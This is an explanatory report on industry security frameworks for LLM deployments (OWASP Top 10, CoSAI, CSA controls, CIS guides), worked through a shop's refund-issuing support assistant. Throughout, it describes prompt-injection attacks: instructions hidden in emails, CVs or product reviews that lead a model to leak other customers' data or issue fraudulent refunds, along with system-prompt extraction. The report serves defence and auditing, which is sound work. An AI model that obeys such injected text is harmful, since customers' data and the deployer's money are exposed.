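# Industry frameworks for securing large language model deployments: defence, evaluation and earlier security checks

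## What an LLM deployment consists of and who writes security guidance for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. A deployment is an LLM in use inside a product, together with its prompts, data sources, tools and surrounding software. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the one that uses it in a product is the deployer. A shop or a bank is usually only a deployer, but it still decides what the model may read and do, so it is responsible for much of the product's security.

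Several industry bodies publish free guidance on securing LLM deployments. The best known are the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). Government agencies, standards organisations and Chinese industry alliances also publish guidance. Companies can follow as much of the industry guidance as they choose, unless a law or contract makes some of it binding.

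### One request through a support assistant

An online shop might have a support assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches the order database and can issue refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in her last order arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The customer's email is the user text. Anyone with an email address can send one, so the system takes input from strangers at its first step. Customers may include a home address or card details worth stealing, and attackers may include sentences written to steer the model. Attackers can also run up the shop's bill by sending many very long emails, because developers commonly charge by the amount of text their models process.

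Before the email reaches the model, the shop's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, to refund up to $50 and never to discuss other customers. Customers do not see it, but a persistent customer can often get the model to repeat it, including any password or discount code an employee has pasted into it. An intruder who can edit the system prompt can change how the assistant behaves towards every customer.

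The software then looks up the customer's order, her earlier emails and the returns policy, and adds them to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search does not check whose order it is fetching, another customer's details can enter the input and then appear in the reply. Retrieved text can also carry hostile instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from a user or a document as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document that the system processes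 and the attacker has no direct access to the system. In the shop's case, that document could be an old email or a product review.

The model receives all of this and continues it. CoSAI's charter (2024) lists the main attacks on the model itself, including stealing the model, poisoning its training data and extracting confidential information from that data. A shop that rents its model from a developer can do little about these attacks on its own. Renting also means customers' emails leave the shop's computers.

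The model returns more text. Some of it may be a reply to the customer, which can leak data, promise money the shop does not owe, or contain a link or code that does damage when she opens it. Some may be a tool call, which is a short structured request, such as one to refund a given amount on a specific order. The model cannot move money itself, so ordinary software reads the request and passes it to the payment system. A model that can act through tools like this, usually over several steps, is called an agent. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can get a model to use any tool connected to it, and to estimate the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the tool. For the shop, that damage could be refunds on every order the assistant can access, up to whatever limit the payment system enforces.

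The software also logs inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker usually has to refine an attack over several attempts, as David C notes, so failed tool calls in the log can give early warning. The log also collects customers' addresses and complaints in one place, and an intruder who can alter it can remove evidence of fraud.

### Where ordinary software security stops

Most of these parts are ordinary software that standard security practice covers, but that practice is not enough for the model itself. The order database needs access rights, the payment system needs limits and the log needs protection against tampering, whether or not the system includes a language model.

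Security engineers usually first compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that no such remedy exists for LLMs, because a model does not process instructions and data differently. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, and they can mark passages as data or try to detect attacks, but all these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

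David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. He compares it instead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with lower privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is inherently confusable. A deployer can therefore only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and where the remaining risk is still too high, an LLM may be the wrong tool. This is a hedged expert judgement about present models, not a proof. It still means the shop has to ask whether it could bear the loss if the assistant followed instructions in a hostile email, and whether a person should approve refunds.

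Testing is also harder. Software that runs an LLM commonly picks each token at random from among the likelier ones, so the same email can get a refusal one time and a refund the next. One passed test is therefore weak evidence, and testers need to run each test many times and measure how often the assistant passes. A reviewer also cannot find a line in the model that enforces the $50 limit, as they could in a conventional program, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. When the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the assistant may behave differently even if the shop has not changed its own code.

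### Security and safety

For a deployer, the most useful definition of security is protection against an adversary. Safety means avoiding harmful behaviour, whether or not an adversary is involved. An assistant that invents a 90-day returns policy and misleads an honest customer has failed on safety, even though nobody attacked it. An example of a security failure is an assistant refunding a thief who emailed it instructions to do so.

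Researchers distinguish safety from security in different ways. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead treats unintentional harm as a safety matter and deliberate harm as a security matter. These definitions can classify the same incident differently. If a thief tricks the assistant into sending him another customer's address, the incident is entirely a security matter under the second definition. Under the first, it begins as a security failure, and the resulting harm to the customer is a safety matter.

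The distinction between accidents and attacks affects how failures should be measured. Suppose the shop samples 10,000 ordinary emails and finds two wrong refunds. It can reasonably use that rate to estimate next month's accidents, but not fraud, because fraudsters don't send random emails. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls what triggers a one-in-a-million failure may be able to cause it every time. Security analysts therefore prefer to reason from the worst case. Qi and colleagues also observe that training and filters that fail against determined attackers still reduce accidental harm, and they recommend judging the effects on attacks and accidents separately.

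Industry guidance often covers safety and security together. The charter of OWASP's generative AI project commits it to both "security and safety risks". Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, reproduced in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, ranks prompt injection first and misinformation seventh, although misinformation needs no attacker. The CSA launched an "AI Safety Initiative" in December 2023 to write guidelines for both safety and security, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2023). CoSAI, by contrast, excluded misinformation, hallucinations, bias and abusive content from its scope in 2024. CoSAI is therefore unlikely to help the shop with the invented returns policy, and a document with "safety" in its title may still cover attackers.

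### Five kinds of document

The frameworks do different jobs, so they compete less than they seem to. A risk list names a small number of problems, usually in order of importance, so that a team knows where to look first. OWASP's Top 10 is the standard example. A threat catalogue describes the techniques attackers use. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI systems called ATLAS, and OWASP (2025) published a taxonomy of threats to agents. A control catalogue, such as the CSA's AI Controls Matrix from 2025, sets out measures that an organisation can adopt and an auditor can check. A test procedure explains how to probe a system for weaknesses. OWASP's guide of January 2025 does this for red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would. A lifecycle framework assigns the work to stages, from design to retirement. The European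 standards body ETSI organises its baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223, by these stages.

All five kinds of guidance would apply to the cracked-kettle request. The shop learns from a risk list that prompt injection and excessive agency (OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) deserve attention. A threat catalogue describes the attack route, in which an instruction planted in an email leads to a payment. The matching control might be a refund limit that the payment system enforces, and the test might be to send hostile emails to a copy of the assistant. The lifecycle framework determines whether the shop runs that test before launch, after every change, or both.

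Real documents don't always fit neatly into one of these kinds. OWASP's Top 10 also suggests countermeasures, and many of CoSAI's papers each cover a single subject, such as incident response or the connections between models and tools. But a deployer who mistakes one kind for another can make serious errors. For example, a company cannot strictly "comply with" a Top 10, because a ranking of risks contains no finite set of requirements for an auditor to check.

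### The authors and their funding

OWASP is an online community, backed by a non-profit foundation, that has long published free material on web application security. A small group there started the Top 10 for LLM applications in May 2023. In March 2025 OWASP turned this effort into its GenAI Security Project, which includes the list as one of several initiatives. OWASP said at the time that the project had over 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 active community members. In September, OWASP (2026) announced more than 30,000 members, but this figure counts members on LinkedIn, so it is a better measure of the project's audience than of how many people contribute to it.

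Google spent about a year assembling the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and launched it in July 2024, with Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the founding companies (Adkins and Venables, 2024, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*). OASIS Open, a standards consortium, hosts it. Anyone may contribute, but the governing board, which approves official publications, has one voting representative from each sponsoring organisation and one from the technical steering committee, according to CoSAI. Meta joined in February 2026, and OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) reported more than 40 partner organisations.

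Of the three, the CSA has worked on hosted computing the longest. Cloud Security Alliance's *History* dates its founding to late 2008 and names three charter companies, PGP, Qualys and Zscaler, all of which sold security products. The CSA now does some of its AI work through the CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit it launched in 2026.

| Body | Who takes part | Funding | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|
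| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Volunteers; initiative leads, core team and board hold the binding votes | OWASP Foundation; company sponsors | Top 10 lists, threat and red teaming guides, directory of security products |
| CoSAI | Over 40 partner organisations; outside contributors | Company sponsors | Papers on signing model files, incident response, agent identity, shared responsibility |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Companies, individual volunteers, regional chapters | Corporate members, training and certification; donations and grants for CSAI | Cloud and AI control matrices, public registry of assessments, professional certificates |

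Security vendors pay for part of this guidance and help to write it. OWASP opened its sponsorship programme in November 2024, and OWASP (2024) named HiddenLayer, Lakera, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk among its first sponsors. Sponsorship costs between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*. The benefits include the sponsor's logo in each publication, but OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* states that sponsorship does not affect the project's governance. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 and sits on the project's board, works for the security company Exabeam. Palo Alto Networks describes itself as a contributor to the 2026 list, and OWASP's *Core Team Member* lists a director from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The project's rules, set out in OWASP's *Project Governance*, contain no provision on conflicts of interest.

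The CSA has similar ties. Rubrik, a company known for backup and recovery software, is the lead founding partner of a CSAI programme on protecting and recovering data in the age of AI agents (Cloud Security Alliance, *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with no security product to sell, also funds the CSAI Foundation.

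None of this is evidence that a sponsor has bought a place in a ranking. Vendors also see many attacks, and guidance written without them would probably be poorer. It is more likely that the guidance overemphasises problems for which somebody sells a product. The NCSC article is a useful check because it comes from a government body. David C takes prompt injection as seriously as OWASP does, but warns against any product that claims to stop it and emphasises fixed, non-LLM limits on what the system can do. For the shop, that could be a refund cap in its own payment code.

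Agreement between the bodies is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. CoSAI (2026) welcomed both OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance to its technical steering committee to align their efforts. When all three recommend the same measure, the recommendation comes from overlapping groups of people, so a deployer should still ask what tests or incidents support it.

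## How the frameworks identify and rank risks

OWASP based the earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM applications entirely on practitioners' votes. For the third edition, released on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), it also counted recorded incidents, though votes still determine most of the ranking.

### The ten entries

The table gives each entry's rank in the 2026 and 2025 lists. It condenses longer accounts by Respan (2026), which sells testing software for agents, and Eric (2026), whose *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* is an overview in Chinese.

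| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in an email, document, image or other input | The deployer, and customers whose data or money the model can reach |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data gets out through a reply, a log or a tool call | The people and companies the data describes |
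| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output does real damage | The deployer, and anyone whose records the tools can change |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is harmful or is not what its label claims | Deployers that install it, and their users |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves | Users who rely on the answers |
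| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests set off expensive computation, or let a rival copy the model | The deployer that pays the bill, customers who lose the service, the model's owner |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false but convincing answer | Whoever acts on it, and the people their action affects |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider extracts the system prompt or other hidden text and uses it to plan an attack | The deployer |
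| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The retrieval system reveals documents to the wrong person, or an attacker manipulates what it finds | Customers whose documents share a database |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software runs or displays the model's output without checking it for malicious code | Users whose browsers run the code, and the deployer's servers |

The ninth entry concerns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A RAG system compares embeddings to find relevant documents. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), attackers can reconstruct the original text from embeddings, so the theft of an index of old customer emails is about as serious as the theft of the emails themselves. The eighth entry used to cover only the system prompt. It now includes tool descriptions, policy text and anything else the software gives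 the model without showing the user. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders could discover all of this and to keep passwords out of it.

The entries overlap because they describe different parts of an attack. A diagram in OWASP's guide arranges them in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into the system: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains amplifiers, which turn a small failure into a large one: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. At the centre are the harms: leaked data, exhausted resources and misinformation. For example, a hostile email could use prompt injection to persuade the shop's assistant to pay a thief, and excessive agency would let the assistant make the payment.

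### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Press reports give the number of incidents as either 7,714 or 6,639. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, explained the difference to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. The other 1,075, about 14%, were too vague to use.

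The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment, but they gave the data enough weight to move an entry where the data differed sharply from the vote.

The votes and the incident data differed most on misinformation and prompt injection. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, so it rose from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks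 reach a public database.

The two weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh among the incidents, would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure would score about 2 and rank above it, because the vote and the incidents fully agree on that entry, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP therefore probably either combined scores rather than ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote, or made a separate allowance for the defence effect. The difference matters because a big lead in the vote would show that hundreds of practitioners felt strongly, while an allowance would be a decision by a few project leaders.

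Excessive agency rose from sixth to third because the vote and the incidents both supported a higher rank. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory and access to files had become normal. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth because practitioners now worry more about cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security pointed out that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations.

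Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened it, for example to cover programs that automatically load links in a model's reply. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. That explains only part of the drop, because the three entries that rose past it would have moved it only to eighth. It also fell behind hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, and Invicti describes the scope of vector weaknesses as unchanged. Output handling must have lost weight relative to those two, in the voting or in the incidents. A shop that displays the assistant's replies as web pages has the same problem it had a year earlier.

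### How far to trust the ranking

The defence effect is plausible, but the low count could have other causes. Companies have little incentive to publish successful attacks. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, so they are poorly suited to recording a weakness that all LLMs share. An incident report may also record the stolen data but not the injected instruction that caused the theft. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good defences keep the numbers down. Comparing companies with strong and weak defences would help, but public incident reports rarely describe defences in enough detail.

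Counting incidents also hides how severe each one was. According to DCOD, an unofficial software package called postmark-mcp secretly copied emails from about 300 organisations. A database may list that as one incident, just as it lists a single wrong answer from a chatbot. The ranking also depends on how incidents are classified. In another case DCOD describes, whole databases were extracted through a connection between Cursor, a coding tool, and Supabase, a database service, because the assistant was using an unrestricted administrator account. This could count as either excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure.

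The choice of databases probably affects where misinformation ranks. A model can give a false answer without a software flaw, so false answers are unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, but databases of AI harms do collect them. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation might have stayed near the bottom. Readers can look at incidents directly in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index that tags more than 7,000 entries with OWASP's categories. It too contains only incidents that somebody disclosed.

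The vote measures what practitioners worry about, as Patel observed. People who block attacks for a living will think of prompt injection before a model that invents a returns policy. They may also think of problems their employers sell products for. Wilson, of Exabeam, led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. Lambros is a director at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*, so both leaders work for security vendors. In OWASP's announcement, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Respan instead reports that OWASP was most confident about sensitive information disclosure. The incidents support moving excessive agency up the list, so its rise can be explained without commercial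 interest, but there is little reason to treat third place as more accurate than second or fourth.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents will leave them less able to find and repair their own security gaps. He may be right about agents that maintain software, but OWASP's entry concerns powers beyond what the task needs, and the shop's assistant doesn't need broader refund powers to deal with a broken kettle.

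Even a perfect industry-wide ranking would not settle what the shop should fix first. Eric argues that there is no standard order, because a team must first decide which harm its own system can least tolerate. Respan suggests going through all ten entries and naming the product feature that makes each one possible. For the shop, the refund tool allows excessive agency and the search allows vector weaknesses. The shop does not train a model, so poisoning during training is mainly its supplier's concern, but someone could still poison the product reviews that the assistant retrieves. Teams should also record which edition they used, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

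### Attack catalogues and risk maps

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues threats but does not rank risks. MITRE based it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as gaining access or taking data out. Under each tactic it lists techniques, which are specific ways of achieving that aim. Its case studies, some of real attacks and some of research exercises, trace the techniques used from start to finish.

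This helps the shop think through an attack in order. A thief might first work out that a program answers the emails, perhaps because replies arrive within seconds. He then writes an email containing hidden instructions, gets the model to call the refund tool and receives the money. The shop could detect or stop him at any of these steps. ATLAS is less useful for setting priorities, because a technique that only researchers have demonstrated can appear beside one that criminals use regularly.

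CoSAI's Risk Map is organised around the parts of the system: data, infrastructure, models and applications. It grew out of the Secure AI Framework, which Google introduced in 2023, and Google later contributed its risk map data to CoSAI. The map shows where each risk enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. It also connects risks to controls and, unlike a ranked list, divides the work between roles, such as the organisation that creates a model and the one that uses it. For prompt injection, the developer can train the model to resist hostile instructions, while a shop that uses the model has to limit what its refund tool will do.

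Teams can use these frameworks together. According to Invicti, an appendix to the OWASP list links its ten entries to ATLAS and eight other frameworks. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, which also applies to an assistant that can issue refunds.

### A threat model for the support assistant

A threat model is a structured account of what a team wants to protect, who might attack it, and how they could reach it. Suppose the shop's assistant can search every customer's orders. The payment system refunds only orders placed by the person who sent the email, but it will refund the full price because the $50 limit is only in the system prompt.

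The shop's main assets are its money, its customers' personal data, its budget for running the model and its log.

The security company Citadelo advises listing every place where untrusted content reaches the model and deciding what the worst outcome would be if that content contained malicious instructions. For the shop, these entry points are new emails and attachments, and the old emails and product reviews that the search retrieves. An attacker could plant instructions in a review weeks before the assistant reads it. Employees who edit the system prompt and the developer who updates the model could also introduce problems, but far fewer people have that access.

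A trust boundary is a point where text or a request passes between parts of the system that the shop trusts to different degrees. The shop has one where emails arrive, one where the model sends requests to the database and payment system, and one where the reply leaves for the customer. Because the shop rents its model, it has another between its own computers and the developer's. But no boundary separates the system prompt from a stranger's email inside the model's input, so ordinary code has to check each tool call against facts the email cannot change, such as which account the sender has verified.

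The table compares three threats. The figures are invented, but a real shop could replace them with its own estimates.

| Threat | How it happens | Likelihood in a year | Damage each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | An attacker's email gets the assistant to reveal many other customers' orders | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Refund fraud | A buyer keeps the goods and emails instructions that override the $50 limit | 40 cases | $120 | $4,800 |
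| Running up the bill | An attacker sends thousands of long emails | 50% | $3,000 | $1,500 |

Refund fraud is by far the most likely of the three, but data theft comes first because one large leak would cost so much. The 5% is a guess that the shop has no good way to refine, but data theft stays first as long as its yearly chance is above 1.2%, since 1.2% of $400,000 is $4,800, the average yearly loss from refund fraud. A year without a leak would not show that the chance is below 1.2%. The average also understates the risk of data theft for a small shop, which could absorb $4,800 of fraud spread over a year but might not survive a single loss of $400,000.

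The ranking changes when the design changes. If the shop limits the search to the sender's own orders, large-scale data theft through the assistant becomes much harder and refund fraud probably moves to first place. If the payment system then enforces the $50 limit, 40 frauds would cost at most $2,000.

Data theft and refund fraud both begin with prompt injection, and excessive agency makes them worse, so the shop gains little by treating OWASP's first and third entries as separate projects. Supply chain risks, fourth on OWASP's list, are not among the shop's first three, though they might be if it downloaded and ran its own model. Misinformation is missing because it needs no attacker, so the shop has to track it separately.

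## How risks become controls, owners and audits

Data theft ranks first in the shop's threat model. To address this risk, the shop has to decide what result it wants, build a safeguard that achieves it, make one person responsible for the safeguard and keep evidence that it works. Guidance on these steps is available from the CSA, CoSAI and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit that maintains a widely used list of basic security measures.

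### From a leak to an audit

In the simplest case of data disclosure, a customer asks about her kettle and the assistant replies with a stranger's address. The table shows this risk at each stage from the threat model to an audit.

| Step | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm to avoid | The assistant shows one customer another customer's order |
| Control objective | The result the company wants, whatever the method | Each search returns only records that the sender may see |
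| Measure | The mechanism that achieves it | The search program takes the customer number from the sender's verified account and ignores any number the model supplies |
| Owner | The person who answers for it | The head of engineering |
| Evidence | Records that the measure exists and works | The program's code, test results and search logs |
| Audit | An independent check | An assessor compares logged searches with the accounts that sent the emails |

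A team can choose a measure that does not achieve its objective. For example, a shop could write "never discuss other customers" in the system prompt and record the objective as met, even though a hostile email might override that instruction.

A filter in the search program does not have this weakness, but it only prevents leaks through search. Many applications save replies and reuse them to avoid paying a model to write the same one twice. If the shop's software saves a reply containing one customer's address and reuses it for the next person with a cracked kettle, neither the search nor its filter runs. Saved replies therefore need their own measure, owner and evidence.

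Audits can also miss leaks. If an assessor checks 50 randomly chosen searches and finds no leak, the true leak rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The assessor would learn more by also reading the filter's code and trying to defeat it from a test account.

### The AI Controls Matrix

A company can take its control objectives from the CSA's AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a free spreadsheet, instead of writing its own. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 objectives in 18 domains. The AICM includes everything in the CSA's older matrix for cloud computing and adds a domain on model security, with 13 controls against problems such as poisoning and unauthorised access to a model.

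The CSA labels each objective by whether it is specific to AI, who owns it, which technical layer it concerns, when in the system's life it applies and which of nine threats it addresses (Catteddu, 2025, *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*). One of the nine threats is "Sensitive data disclosure", so the shop can shorten the list by filtering the spreadsheet by that threat and its own role.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) distinguishes five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, AI customer, and "orchestrated service provider", which runs a platform connecting models to a company's other systems. The shop is an application provider because it built the assistant. If it had bought a finished product, it would be an AI customer.

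The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also publishes audit steps for each role. These are some of the controls relevant to the leak, condensed from its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026).

| Control | Subject | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-05 | Security testing | Tests that try to extract data through the model's replies |
| AIS-10 | Output checks | Red teaming of outputs, and improvements based on the findings |
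| AIS-11 | Limits on agents | A list of permitted actions, and technical enforcement of it |
| AIS-14 | Saved replies and other caches | Separation between different users' content |
| A&A-02 | Independent assessment | A review at least once a year that covers AI risks |
| A&A-06 | Repairs | An owner, a status and proof of completion for each finding |

The search filter also falls under other headings. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links the "access enforcement" control of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to three AICM controls, one each in the domains for data security, access management and model security. One piece of code can therefore serve as evidence for several entries, so meeting the 247 objectives takes less work than it would if each needed its own evidence.

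AIS-05 and AIS-10 are broad objectives that set no maximum leak rate, so the shop writes its own acceptance criteria. That is reasonable in a document for both kettle shops and hospitals, but two companies can meet the same objective with very different results.

AIS-15 is harder to defend. It requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" users' instructions from data and from the system prompt, but David C of the NCSC argues that current models cannot do this reliably. An auditor can confirm that the shop puts special markers around customers' text, and the shop may pass even if a hostile email can still manipulate the model. Passing is therefore evidence only that the shop has used the available techniques.

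### What a STAR for AI listing means

STAR for AI is the CSA's assurance scheme, which lists participating companies in a public registry. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire, now 320 questions long, on the AICM's controls. No outsider audits the answers, but the company can submit them to Valid-AI-ted, an automated grading service, to earn a badge.

Level 2 adds third-party assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes routes based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for AI. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls.

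Buyers should check what the third party examined. When Level 2 opened in November 2025, it required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. For the certificate, an accredited body audited the company's management system, meaning its policies, roles and reviews. But the company itself answered the questions about particular controls, and software graded the answers. The CSA now says the ISO/IEC 42001 route will also include an assessment of the additional AI controls. A shop choosing a supplier should still ask for the audit report and find out which controls the auditor tested, because a supplier can have a well-run management system and a search tool that doesn't check whose order it is fetching.

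### Extending controls a company already has

Companies that already follow the CIS Critical Security Controls may not want to start again with the AICM. In 2026 CIS and two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security, published three guides that apply those controls to AI. The guides cover, respectively, LLMs, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The agent and MCP guides are meant to extend the controls to software that makes its own decisions and calls other programs.

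According to the Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, the LLM guide mostly asks companies to apply their existing practices for data and software to LLMs. Companies treat prompts, replies, logs and embeddings as sensitive data, with access limits and deletion dates. They treat models as software, so they keep a register of them, stay on a fixed version until they choose to change, and retire old models. The shop therefore needs to give the assistant's log the same protection as the order database.

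CIS treats the text a model retrieves as a security boundary, which it calls a new idea for many teams. Its claim that its approach requires no additional skills or learning is therefore optimistic.

### Which party answers for what

The search filter has an obvious owner within the shop, but ownership is less clear when several companies supply parts of the system. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and asks companies to name exactly one accountable party for each component. That party answers for the result even if others do the work.

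Deployers cannot assign this role to the software. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay the passenger $812.02.

CoSAI works through a case much like the shop's, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to extract personal data from a customer-service chatbot. The table combines that case with the duties and evidence CoSAI lists elsewhere in the framework.

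| Party | General duties | Part in the leak | Evidence it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train and test the model; publish weaknesses and version changes | How easily the model follows injected instructions | A description of the model and its training data; red teaming results |
| Cloud host | Secure the computers; report incidents | Whether one client's system can reach another's | An SOC 2 report; a summary of attack tests |
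| Deployer | Build access controls and filters; classify data; plan for incidents | Which records the assistant can reach | Design documents, safety tests, a list of risks |
| User | Follow the rules of use; share little data; report problems | Whether anyone reports the wrong address | None listed separately |

The shop fills two of CoSAI's roles, because it wrote the application and runs the business that uses it. If it hired a software firm to build the assistant, the firm would be accountable for the access controls and the shop for telling the firm which records are private. Under CoSAI's scheme, accountability also depends on what a company buys. A company that builds on a rented platform is accountable for its system prompt, but if it buys a finished product, the supplier is accountable for the prompt. In both cases the buyer is accountable for user input. This last rule suits an office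 whose own employees type the questions better than it suits a shop that receives emails from strangers.

CoSAI does not always follow its rule of one accountable party. On a rented platform, the buyer and the provider share accountability for retrieved documents, through which another customer's order could enter the model's input. CoSAI's summary of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. At the highest levels of autonomy, the application's developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for an agent's behaviour. A deployer has to settle these cases in its contracts.

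Another assignment of responsibility would not help with this leak. CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for content filtering, but a filter cannot distinguish a stranger's address from the customer's own without information about which customer is asking, and only the shop's software has that information.

The shop can send hostile emails to its own assistant and count how many succeed, but it still needs the developer for other facts. It cannot inspect the training data, read the developer's unpublished test results or learn of a weakness that another client reported in private. CIS also warns that providers sometimes update models silently, so a month-old test may describe a model the shop no longer uses.

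CoSAI expects developers to share much of this information, but its framework cannot compel them, and CoSAI leaves penalties to laws and contracts. The named contributors, including Meta, Anthropic and IBM, are all technology companies. A large bank may be able to negotiate for test results and advance notice of changes, while a small shop probably has to accept standard terms. For the shop, the framework is most useful as a list of questions to ask before choosing a supplier. The shop should assume that a model has poor resistance to prompt injection if the developer won't describe how the model resists it.

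### Duplicate guidance

The shop could now be using OWASP's risks, the CSA's objectives, CIS's guides and CoSAI's layers, and NIST is preparing a Cyber AI Profile and control overlays. These frameworks use different terms. For example, the CSA calls the shop an "application provider" and CoSAI calls it an "application developer". The shop may have to describe its search filter separately under each framework. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says in the institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect.

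OWASP has responded with a crosswalk, a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another. According to OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, the table connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. A team worried about data disclosure can look up related controls in whichever framework its customers or regulators use. Keeping the table current will take effort, because there are 1,275 possible pairs of vulnerability and framework, and every new edition of a framework means checking some of them again.

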